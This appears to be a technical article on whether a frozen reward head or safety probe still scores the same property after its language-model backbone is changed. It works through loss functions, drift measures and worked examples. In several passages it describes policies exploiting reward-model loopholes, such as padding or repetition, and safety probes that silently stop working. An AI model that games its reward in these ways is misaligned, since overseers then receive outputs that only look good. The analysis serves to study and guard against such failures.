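# Whether a reward head keeps its meaning when the model beneath it changes

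## What a reward head is and how the model beneath it changes

A reward model is a neural network that rates how good a piece of text is with a single number, called the score or reward. Developers train reward models on human judgements and then use the scores in place of the humans, who could not read every response that a language model produces in training. Nearly all of a reward model is an ordinary language model, called the backbone, which turns text into an internal state. The last layer, the reward head, turns that internal state into the score.

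The head is much smaller than the backbone. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of two public reward models that Nadaf (2026) examined in *reward-lens*, the internal state is a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the head needs 4,096 weights, while the backbone has about eight billion. A developer might therefore keep the head and change only the backbone, by training it further on a new subject, compressing it, or averaging it with another model. A frozen head is one whose weights stay the same while the backbone changes. Using it on a backbone other than the one it was trained with is a transplant.

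A transplanted reward head still returns a number, so nothing visibly breaks, but the number may no longer measure the same thing. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes this risk for safety classifiers of the same form, where an updated model may still encode the relevant distinction but the old classifier no longer detects it reliably.

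### From predicting words to giving a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of activations for each token, the representation h. A final layer then converts the last of these vectors into a probability for every token that could come next. To build a reward model, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, replaced this word-predicting layer with a linear layer that has one output, which is the usual method. The new layer computes

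r = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, the dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and b is a constant.

The default, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to take h from the last layer at the last token that isn't padding. In a model that works from left to right, only that position can draw on the whole prompt and response. The network also produces outputs at earlier tokens, but the standard recipe discards them, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out. A normalisation step between the last layer and the head scales the vector to a standard size.

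Some reward models have no such head. *RRC* (2026) divides current designs into discriminative models, which output a score directly, and generative models, which generate a judgment as text. Only discriminative models have a head to transplant, and the single linear layer has variants. ArmoRM, the other model that Nadaf examined, has 19 outputs for different objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt.

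### The Bradley-Terry loss

The training data are pairs of responses to one prompt, with a label for the response that people preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assigns each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Lambert writes each strength as e^r, so that r can be any number, and divides top and bottom by the preferred response's term. With r_c for the score of the preferred ("chosen") response and r_r for that of the rejected one, this gives

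P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_c − r_r)) = σ(r_c − r_r)

where σ is the logistic function. Training makes the observed preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

L = −log σ(r_c − r_r)

averaged over all pairs.

In a toy example, the representation has two numbers, and the head has w = (0.6, −0.3) and b = 0.1. The backbone turns the preferred response into h = (3, 1) and the rejected one into h = (2, 3). The scores are then 1.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.6 and 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.4. The difference is 1.2, so the model's probability for the human choice is σ(1.2) ≈ 0.77 and the loss is about 0.26. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.23 and the loss 1.46. Equal scores would give a loss of log 2, about 0.693. The constant b cancels in the subtraction, so training on pairs does not determine where zero lies on the scale.

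The loss changes the backbone as well as the head. In the toy case, a training step moves the head's weights w in proportion to (1 − 0.77) times the difference between the two representations, here 0.23 × (1, −2). The same error signal passes back through the head and pushes the preferred response's representation in the direction of w and the rejected response's in the opposite direction. Training therefore fits the backbone and head to each other.

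Training the head and the backbone together is common. *CRISP* (2026) put a randomly initialised linear head on each of two Qwen3 models and updated every weight. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trained the head in full and the backbone through a small adapter. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fitted the head alone before joint training, because starting joint training with a random head can distort the backbone's existing features. *OR Else* (2026) instead kept the backbone fixed and trained only the head, a small nonlinear network of about a million weights.

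### What people do with the score

Developers use reward scores to rank several responses, to filter data and to train other models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested ranking with best-of-N sampling, generating 16 answers to each prompt and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest. This method depends only on the order of the 16 scores, but filtering with a fixed cutoff also depends on how high the scores are.

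In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The size of the differences between scores matters here, as well as the order of the scores. A transplanted head can therefore be good enough for one of these uses but not for another.

### How the backbone changes

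Full fine-tuning continues training on new data with every weight free to move.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W + s·BA, where s is a fixed scaling factor. For a square matrix of width 4,096, W has 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 16 have 131,072 together, less than one per cent as many. This reduces the resources needed for training, but it does not guarantee a small change in h, because the addition acts on every token in every layer that has an adapter. The user can keep the adapter separate or add it into W ("merged LoRA"). Both versions compute the same function up to rounding, and *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that they degraded frozen safety classifiers almost identically.

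Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, and some methods also round the activations. Quantization adds no new training goal, and h changes because of rounding error. QLoRA trains a LoRA adapter on a quantized model.

Merging combines the weights of two or more networks by arithmetic. Lin and colleagues averaged a reward model with a language model tuned for mathematics or code, giving the language model a share of 0.35 in their main results. A weight of 0.20 in the language model and 0.10 in the reward model then becomes 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.135. They left the reward head unchanged. Ramé and colleagues instead averaged several reward models, including their heads.

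Stitching joins part of one network to part of another through a small fitted map S, called the stitching layer. For a reward head, the score becomes r = w·S(h′) + b, where h′ is the representation from the other network. The map is necessary when the two networks' representations differ in width. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's representations have 4,096 numbers and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's have 3,584, so the dot product of a head from one and a representation from the other is undefined.

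| Change | Width | Tokenizer | Layer numbering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Same | Same, unless the developer adds tokens | Same |
| LoRA, separate or merged | Same | Same | Same |
| Quantization | Same | Same | Same |
| Merging | Same; the method requires one architecture | Usually the same; Lin and colleagues copy over tokens that only one model has | Same |
| Stitching | May differ; S converts it | May differ | No fixed correspondence |

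A new public release of a model often changes several things at once. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, list 18 pairs of successive checkpoints, and in seven of them the model's configuration changed along with its weights. Some releases changed how the model encodes token positions or how much text it accepts, and one enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 32,768 tokens. The chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each message, can also change. A reward head takes its input at the last token, so if the new template ends differently, the head gets the representation of a different token. Shire and Kim had to leave out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because it changed the model's width.

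### Reward heads and safety probes

Much of the best measurement of frozen linear layers has been done on safety probes rather than reward heads. A probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's representations to detect a property, such as whether a request is harmful, usually without changing the model. Its score has the same form as a reward head's, w·h + b. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) first rescales each coordinate of h by constants from the training data, which leaves the score linear in h, and notes that only movement of h along w can change the score. This is also true of a reward head, which is why evidence from probes is relevant. However, probes and reward heads are trained and used differently, and these differences do not all affect the comparison in the same direction.

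A probe has to find a direction that the model already contains, whereas a reward head is usually trained together with its backbone, which may create a direction that exists in no other network. That should make the head more fragile than a probe, especially on a backbone that never went through reward training. However, joint training can also push preferred and rejected responses far apart along w, and a wide gap survives a moderate disturbance.

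Probes and reward heads also sit at different depths. Duan placed probes at layers 4 to 24, and Tsatsos's selection rule chose layer 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, while a reward head sits after the last layer. Fine-tuning tends to change the last layers most. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared models before and after fine-tuning using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score from 0 to 1. In the 32-billion-weight OLMo2, the score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the final layer. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers, across all its models and tasks. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that instruction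 tuning changed how the late layers of Gemma-2-9B responded to instructions but not to ordinary web text, and reward models mostly score instructions.

Moving the head to an earlier layer is no easy escape. Nadaf applied the Skywork head to every layer in turn and found that the gap between preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way up. (In ArmoRM the figure was between 64% and 78%, depending on the type of response.)

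However, the evidence for fragility at the last layer is incomplete. The three layer-by-layer comparisons concern language models, not reward models, and Duan's probes degraded most under QLoRA at the middle layers. The normalisation step also gives a reward head some protection that a plain probe lacks, because it cancels any update that only makes h longer or shorter. But an update can also change the normalisation's own weights, which are part of the backbone.

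The reward head has a clear advantage over a probe because it compares responses to the same prompt. If a new backbone adds the same amount to both scores, their order doesn't change. A probe usually compares different prompts against one fixed threshold, so the same shift can push harmless prompts across it. The reward head loses this advantage when someone uses a fixed cutoff to filter responses. Smaller margins may also partly offset the advantage, since two competent answers to one question are probably closer together than a harmful request and a harmless one.

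In reinforcement learning, a policy moves towards whatever the reward head scores highest, including text that scores highly by mistake. Ramé and colleagues describe this as exploiting loopholes in the reward model. A transplant may disturb the scores of only a few odd responses, which hardly affects how the head ranks ordinary answers, but reinforcement learning can push the policy towards those odd responses. Probes sometimes face attackers, but most are used only for monitoring. Results from probes are therefore a fair first guide to how a head will rank ordinary responses, but they are likely to overestimate how well it will work in reinforcement learning.

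### A changed backbone is not a changed input

A reward model can also score text wrongly even when its weights haven't changed. During reinforcement learning, the policy drifts and begins to write text unlike anything in the preference data. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) found that reward models with a scalar score fit their training distribution well but tend to overfit it and generalise less well to unfamiliar data. Because this problem comes from changed inputs, it needs different remedies than changed weights do, such as fresh preference data.

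Scoring a fixed text again can distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the backbone. The text's score stays the same if only the inputs have changed, but may differ if the backbone has changed. Shire and Kim based their measurements on this principle, holding the prompts constant while replacing the model.

Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different lineage than the policy or had learned from different prompts. Each reward model kept its own backbone throughout, and the mismatch was between the reward model and the policy's training. The drop is therefore not evidence about transplants and does not count against frozen heads.

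## What it means to keep scoring the same property

The original model gives response y on prompt x a score r(x, y). Moving its reward head to a changed backbone produces a second score, r′(x, y), for the same prompt and response. The two scores will rarely agree exactly, so a developer has to decide which differences matter.

### Five criteria

At least five criteria of sameness are reasonable:

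- Equal scores: r′(x, y) = r(x, y) for every prompt and response.
- Same ordering: for each prompt, r′ ranks the responses in the same order as r.
- Same decisions: r′ is above a fixed threshold exactly when r is.
- Same response to edits: when someone changes only the property in question, for instance by correcting an error without altering length or tone, r and r′ move in the same direction.
- Same trained policy: reinforcement learning on r′ leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning on r.

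The table assumes that every criterion applies to the same set of inputs. Its last row also assumes the usual training objective for language models, explained below.

| If this holds | Equal scores | Same ordering | Same decisions | Same response to edits | Same trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same ordering | No | – | No | Yes | No |
| Same decisions | No | No | – | No | No |
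| Same response to edits | No | No | No | – | No |
| Same trained policy | No | Yes | No | Yes | – |

Simple counterexamples explain most of the "No" entries. Adding a constant to every score preserves the ordering but can change which responses pass a fixed cutoff. If two responses that scored 1.6 and 1.2 swap scores, their order changes but both still pass a cutoff of 1. If r′ equals r plus a bonus for length, an edit that doesn't change length changes both scores by the same amount, but the two functions rank many ordinary responses differently.

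The relation between ordering and the trained policy takes more explaining. Reinforcement learning on a language model normally maximises the average score minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the best policy under this objective as

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

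where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Suppose that a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely at the start, with scores of 1.6 and 0.4, and that β is 1. The best policy gives the better response with probability 0.77. If the new backbone doubles every score, the ordering is unchanged but the probability rises to 0.92.

The same formula can be solved for the score to give r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). If r and r′ lead to the same policy, they can differ only in the last term, which depends on the prompt and not on the response, so they must rank the responses to each prompt in the same order. This holds only because of the penalty. Without it, the best policy produces only the top response, whatever the order of the rest. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the user ranks three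 outcomes A > B > C and the learned reward ranks them A > C > B. An agent following either ranking goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, an agent following the learned reward goes to C, the user's least favourite.

The speed of training can also change while the ordering of responses stays the same. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance of the reward model's scores on the policy's responses, raised to the power of −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The paper also shows that training can be slower with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly than with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This second result assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, but experiments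 with models of up to eight billion parameters agreed with the theory. Developers commonly normalise scores before training, which would undo a uniform rescaling but not the effect of a new backbone that brings scores closer together on only some prompts.

### What preference data leave undetermined

Some differences between r and r′ cannot count as errors, because the training data never settled them. Take any function f of the prompt alone and add it to the reward, so that r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so f cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss:

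r̃_c − r̃_r = (r_c + f(x)) − (r_r + f(x)) = r_c − r_r

Adding a function f of the prompt alone to the reward leaves the loss unchanged for every pair, because f cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The constant b is the special case in which f is the same for all prompts. Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards that differ by such a function as equivalent, since they imply the same preferences and the same best policy under the KL penalty. A score of 1.6 on one prompt and 0.4 on another therefore doesn't show that the first response is better. A fixed cutoff across prompts depends on f, which preference training doesn't determine.

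Multiplying all scores by a positive constant c keeps the ranking the same but changes the loss for a pair to −log σ(c(r_c − r_r)). For a pair with a difference of 1.2, doubling the scores reduces the loss from 0.26 to 0.09 if the model ranked the pair correctly, but raises it from 1.46 to 2.49 if it ranked the pair incorrectly. If 77% of people prefer one response to another, the average loss is 0.54 at a difference of 1.2 and 0.64 at a difference of 2.4, so training favours the smaller difference. The scale of the scores therefore reflects how often people agree, not only which response they prefer.

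In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions would remain compatible with an unlimited amount of each kind of data. The data are good enough for a given use if all of those functions give the same result in that use. They found that noisy comparisons carry more information than perfect ones. When people make more mistakes on close pairs, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the error rate shows how far apart the two options are, while comparisons without errors show only their order.

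Two reward functions can put responses in the same order and still rank policies differently when a policy's output is random. Suppose three responses have scores of 0, 1 and 2. A policy that always gives the middle response averages 1, and so does a policy that picks one of the other two with equal probability. If r′ gives the same responses scores of 0, 1 and 10, their order is unchanged, but the first policy still averages 1 while the second now averages 5.

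These results assume unlimited data and errors of exactly the right form, so a real reward model's scale is less certain than in theory. They also allow comparisons between different starting points, which leave only one overall constant undetermined. Preference data for language models compare only responses to the same prompt, so a separate constant for each prompt remains undetermined.

The score's units also depend on the training method. Nadaf found typical gaps between preferred and rejected responses of 4 to 10 units in the Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM. ArmoRM's training explains much of this difference. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained ArmoRM's outputs to predict ratings between 0 and 1. They then multiplied the combined score by a trainable factor, initially 100, before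 applying the Bradley-Terry loss.

Safety probes, by contrast, are trained on labels that mark individual texts as positive or negative, so adding a function of the prompt to a probe's scores would change the loss. A probe's threshold therefore has a basis in its training data that a reward head's threshold usually lacks.

### Distances that ignore harmless differences

A useful measure of drift should be zero when r and r′ differ only in ways that don't matter. Gleave and colleagues designed such a measure for general reinforcement learning, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It removes potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount on future rewards. Over a whole episode, these additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state, so the best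 policy stays the same. For a language model, the starting state is the prompt, and the leftover term is the function f(x) above.

EPIC works in two steps. It first replaces each reward by a standard version, subtracting averages over randomly drawn states and actions so that any shaping disappears. It then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards and turns it into a distance:

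D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Adding a constant to either reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the correlation. A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, and a correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the loss from optimising one reward in place of the other, provided the sampled inputs cover what the resulting policies do.

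*STARC* (2023), by Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, strengthens this. A STARC distance also standardises the rewards, then divides each by its size and measures how far apart they are. It is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and it gives both lower and upper bounds on the worst-case loss. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. The extra standardisation concerns actions with random outcomes, so it should matter little for text, where adding a token to a prompt has only one result.

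Neither EPIC nor STARC transfers directly to reward heads. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC's first step evaluates a learned reward on inputs outside the reward's training distribution, where its values may be inaccurate. Estimates from samples can also be far from zero when the true distance is zero. For example, in a simulated robot-arm task, STARC's estimate was 0.90 between a reward and a shaped version of it, and 1.71 between a reward and its exact opposite. Heads that score each finished response once can be compared more simply, by subtracting each prompt's average score over a fixed set of responses and correlating the two heads' remaining scores.

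Both distances also ignore scale, which matters when β is fixed. The two policies above, which chose the better response with probabilities of 0.77 and 0.92, came from rewards at distance zero from each other. A developer who relies on such a distance must therefore rescale the scores or adjust β before training.

### Two heads that agree on 95% of pairs

Suppose the original head scores helpfulness, but the transplanted head scores length because the backbone changed. A developer compares the two heads on 1,000 test pairs. The more helpful response is longer in 950 pairs and shorter in the other 50, so the heads agree on 95% of the pairs. The developer could easily conclude that the transplant worked.

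A larger test set of the same kind would only measure the same 95% more precisely. The distances also barely separate helpfulness from length on these inputs. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, agreement on 95% of pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.99 and a Pearson distance of 0.08.

Edits that change one thing at a time separate the two heads at once. Let the original head's score be a helpfulness rating and the new head's score be length in hundreds of words:

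| Response | Helpfulness | Length | Original head | Transplanted head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Padded with repetition | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Error corrected, same length | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Padding changes only the transplanted head's score, and the correction changes only the original's. The heads disagree on all 50 pairs in which the shorter response is more helpful, so those pairs would show the same difference, but an overall average hides it. The same test works for a safety probe that has come to depend on, say, alarming words.

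A reward head meant to score helpfulness could plausibly be scoring length instead. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them. Most of ArmoRM's 19 outputs correlated strongly with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each output, choosing the multiple that brought the correlation to zero on one reference dataset. The correlation could return with a new backbone, or even with a different set of texts.

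### Whether the head scored the named property to begin with

The original head in the example scored helpfulness by assumption, but it is less certain what a real head scores. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that reward models trained on large, noisy datasets can pick up labelling artefacts and unintended biases.

ArmoRM is a good test case because its outputs have names. It is also a cross between a reward model and a set of probes. Wang and colleagues froze the backbone of an existing Bradley-Terry reward model and fitted the 19 linear heads by regression on ratings from eight datasets. The names can be misleading, because two heads are called "helpfulness", one fitted to ratings by human annotators and the other to ratings by GPT-4 under different instructions.

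Other researchers rely on these names. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained policies on pairs of ArmoRM objectives such as honesty and safety, and evaluated the results with ArmoRM objectives too. If a head doesn't score what its name suggests, both the training and the evaluation are wrong in the same way.

An independent audit ran four tests on the 19 heads. The first measured how independent the heads are of one another. Across 1,600 responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between two replies, 25 of the 171 pairs of heads had rank correlations above 0.7. The correlation between the helpfulness and correctness heads was 0.94.

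The second test trained a linear classifier on the backbone's last-layer representation to predict whether a response scored above a head's median. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 92%. This is weak evidence because each head is a linear function of that same representation, so a linear classifier was almost certain to predict its scores well.

In the third test, the heads' weight vectors were close to perpendicular, and their overlap explained only 28% of the variation in the correlations. The rest must come from the representations. For instance, the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if the first coordinate of h has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, the two scores have a correlation of 0.98. A new backbone can therefore change how two frozen heads relate to each other. The audit attributed the overlap to Llama's pretraining, but the backbone had also gone through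 reward training, and the audit didn't separate the two causes.

The last test checked whether each head gave the higher score to the response that people preferred. To pass, a head needed an accuracy of at least 65%, a positive effect size and a statistically significant result. Only one of the 19 heads passed on HH-RLHF, while 17 passed on RewardBench, a benchmark whose subsets each target a particular ability. On HelpSteer2, where people rated responses on five qualities, 18 passed. The audit then selected HelpSteer2 pairs that differed by at least two points on one quality and by at most one point on each of the others:

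| Head | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2, all qualities | HelpSteer2, one quality varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 43% | 65% | 67% |
| Correctness | 45% | 64% | 65% |
| Coherence | 47% | 64% | 67% |
| Complexity | 38% | 61% | 86% |
| Verbosity | 39% | 58% | 95% |

The verbosity head clearly responds to verbosity, although the HH-RLHF result alone would not have suggested it. The low figures on HH-RLHF may reflect the data more than the heads. When people choose the less harmful of two replies, they may prefer a refusal to a more helpful reply, and a sound helpfulness head would then score the rejected reply higher. The evidence for the helpfulness head is still much weaker than for the verbosity head. On the pairs chosen to vary helpfulness, the heads that the audit called safety and engagement did slightly better than the helpfulness head, at 71% and 72%, though a gap of four or five points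 on 200 pairs may be chance.

A more serious problem is that the audit mislabels at least some heads. It reports results for heads named engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, but Wang and colleagues list no such heads, and their only readability head was trained on ratings of code. The audit's totals of 17 and 18 valid heads are therefore weak evidence about ArmoRM's real labels. The results for the five heads in the table are more reliable, since their names appear in both lists and the results for verbosity and complexity fit those names well. But even these heads had an advantage on HelpSteer2, because they were fitted to an earlier HelpSteer dataset with the same five qualities.

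When a head is moved to a new backbone, drift has to be measured against the scores it gave on the original model, not against its label. If a "helpfulness" head matches human judgments on 43% of pairs before the change and 60% afterwards, it may have become more useful, but it has not kept its meaning. If it gives the same results before and after, it hasn't drifted, even if its label describes it poorly. The original scores, including responses to controlled edits, therefore have to be recorded before the backbone changes.

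### The objection that only deployed inputs matter

A practical developer might object that this is too strict, because if two heads agree on every text they will have to score, it doesn't matter that one follows helpfulness and the other length.

For many uses the objection is right. Under the joint normal distribution above, choosing the longest of 16 responses instead of the most helpful one loses only about 1% of the gain in helpfulness. The objection also holds for filtering a dataset that resembles the test set, provided the threshold still works.

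Reinforcement learning is different because, as Skalse and colleagues note in *STARC*, a test set only shows that a reward is accurate on one distribution, and optimising the reward shifts that distribution. A policy rewarded for length can learn to repeat itself, producing the responses on which the two heads disagree. The KL penalty slows this but may not prevent it. With β at 0.1, a score advantage of 1.4 multiplies a response's odds by e^14, or about 1.2 million, so a kind of padding that the starting policy almost never produced can become common.

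A head that ranks or filters text from a fixed source therefore only needs to agree with the original on a fresh sample of deployed inputs. If the head will be used to train a policy, its scores should also change as the original's did when text is edited, including when the edits produce text not yet seen in deployment.

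## How a shift in the representation changes a fixed head's score

A frozen head does the same arithmetic on whatever vector the new backbone gives it, so its scores change only if that vector changes. Let h be the old backbone's representation of a text and h′ the new backbone's. A simple model of drift is

h′ = Ah + c + e

where the matrix A stretches and mixes the coordinates, c is a shift common to all texts, and e is a remainder that can differ from text to text. Every possible change fits this equation, because e takes up whatever A and c leave over, so the model is informative only if e is small. Choosing A and c by least squares makes e as small as possible on average over a given set of texts. On other texts it may be much larger.

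Putting h′ into the head gives

r′ = w·h′ + b = (Aᵀw)·h + b + w·c + w·e

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The frozen head on the new backbone therefore scores texts as a head with weights Aᵀw would have scored them on the old one, apart from a constant w·c and an error w·e. The algebra is the same for reward heads and probes.

There is some theoretical reason to expect a linear map to explain most of the shift. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two language models give identical output scores for every input, an invertible linear map relates their final representations, plus a constant shift if the output layers have biases. If the outputs match only approximately, the map also holds only approximately. However, fine-tuning is usually meant to change the outputs. The proof also requires an output layer whose rank equals the width of the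 representation. A word-predicting layer can meet that condition, but a reward head cannot because it has only one output, so two reward models could give identical scores even if no linear map relates their representations.

A change to the backbone can also ruin the head without changing a single predicted word. *SliceGPT* (2024), a compression method, relies on the fact that a transformer's output stays the same if one rotates its internal states before a normalisation step and reverses the rotation afterwards. A reward head applied to the rotated state without the reversal would score it wrongly. There is no particular reason to expect ordinary fine-tuning to produce a pure rotation, but because this can happen, identical text from the new backbone doesn't show that the head still works.

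### Shifts and shrinkage

If A changes nothing and e is zero, then r′ = r + w·c, and every score moves by the same amount. The order of responses, the effect of an edit on a response's score and the trained policy all stay the same, but decisions based on a fixed threshold may change. The same holds if the shift differs between prompts but not between responses to one prompt, because it then acts like the function f(x) that preference data leave undetermined.

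AUC, the usual measure of a probe's accuracy, does not detect a uniform shift in scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) shifted all scores equally in simulated data. The AUC stayed exactly the same, while accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550, close to guessing. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift.

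Shrinkage multiplies the whole representation by a factor s between 0 and 1, so a score r becomes r′ = s(r − b) + b. With s = 0.5 and b = 0.1, scores of 1.6 and 0.4 become 0.85 and 0.25. The order is unchanged, but the gap halves, so reinforcement learning behaves as if the penalty β had doubled.

Shrinking only some coordinates is worse. Suppose A halves the coordinates that carry helpfulness and leaves the others alone. Helpfulness then counts for half as much relative to everything else in the score, which can change the order of responses. Varshney also simulated weakening the signal relative to the noise, which lowered the AUC by up to 0.13. Refitting the threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy, because moving the threshold can't restore the order.

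### Rotation

Suppose the representation is (quality, length) and the head has weights w = (1, 0) and bias b = 0, so it scores quality alone. Response X is (2, 1) and response Y is (1, 3). Rotating the representation by an angle θ changes the head's score to quality × cos θ − length × sin θ.

| Rotation | Score of X | Score of Y | Effective weights Aᵀw | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.00 | (1, 0) | X |
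| +30° | 1.23 | −0.63 | (0.87, −0.50) | X |
| −30° | 2.23 | 2.37 | (0.87, 0.50) | Y |

After the rotation of −30°, the head adds half a point for each unit of length, so Y scores higher because it is longer. After the rotation of +30°, the head subtracts half a point for each unit, which happens to favour X.

The lead of X over Y is cos θ + 2 sin θ, so X stays ahead for any rotation between about −27° and +153°. Whether a rotation changes the ranking therefore depends on its direction relative to w and to the differences between responses, not just on its size. A rotation of +30° keeps X ahead but can reverse the ranking when the better response is also the longer one. If the better response is (2, 3) and the worse is (1, 1), their scores after that rotation are 0.23 and 0.37, so the worse response scores higher.

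Padding would reveal either rotation, because an extra unit of length now moves the score by half a point, where it left the original score unchanged. Edits to quality alone would not reveal the rotation, because one more point of quality still raises the score, by 0.87.

Over a whole dataset, the loss in AUC depends on how much the responses vary in the new direction that affects the head's score. In a simple reference case that Tsatsos derives for probes, the two classes form round clouds of equal size, and a rotation by θ leaves the frozen probe with cos θ of the separation between them, or 87% at 30°. An AUC of 0.90 then falls to 0.87. If the new direction is length, and length varies three times as much as quality and is unrelated to the label, the same rotation lowers the AUC to 0.74. If length doesn't vary, the AUC doesn't change. Little variation in the new direction is one possible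 reason why the rotations of 17° to 35° that Tsatsos measured hardly changed the AUC.

Length is often related to the label in preference data. If people usually preferred the longer response, a rotation towards length can raise the head's accuracy on test pairs, making the drift look like an improvement.

### Perpendicular movement and remainders

Moving the representation at right angles to w does not change the score. In the example, doubling every length changes the representation a great deal without affecting the score.

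Shifts are rarely exactly perpendicular to w. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.012 with any given w, so almost any shift looks nearly perpendicular, but a long one can still change the score noticeably. In one of Shire and Kim's fine-tuned models, the average harmless prompt moved by 51 units, measured in standard deviations of the coordinates, at a cosine of 0.04 with the probe's weights, which is about 2 units along w.

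The remainder e is the hardest part to test for, because it can affect only a few responses. Suppose it adds 1.5 to the first coordinate of any response that repeats a phrase. If Y repeats itself, its score rises from 1 to 2.5 and it beats X, while ordinary responses keep their scores. Rare repetition would barely affect an average over test pairs, but reinforcement learning could train the policy to repeat phrases. If |w·e| is at most ε for every response, only pairs whose original scores were within 2ε of each other can swap places, but ε is hard to know for text the policy hasn't written yet.

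The table sets out which of the five criteria each kind of change breaks, when it acts on the vector that the head reads.

| Change | Equal scores | Same ordering | Same decisions | Same response to edits | Same trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift with a part along w | Broken | Kept | Can break | Kept | Kept |
| Uniform shrinkage | Broken | Kept | Can break, unless the threshold is b | Kept | Broken, unless β shrinks too |
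| Rotation that tilts w | Broken | Can break | Can break | In the example, kept below 90° for edits to quality, broken for padding | Broken |
| Movement perpendicular to w | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Remainder that depends on the response | Broken | Can break | Can break | Can break | Broken |

### What the final normalisation does

A reward head reads its vector after a normalisation step, and this changes what shifts and shrinkage do. Let u be the output of the last layer before that step. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides u by the root mean square of its d coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. If v is the head's weight vector with those learned weights multiplied in, the score is

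r = √d · (v·u)/‖u‖ + b

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. Only the direction of u matters, not its length, as *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows for inputs in general, but the step doesn't remove shifts. LayerNorm, which *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) notes in the Pythia models, first subtracts the average of the coordinates. That removes a shift only if it adds the same number to every coordinate.

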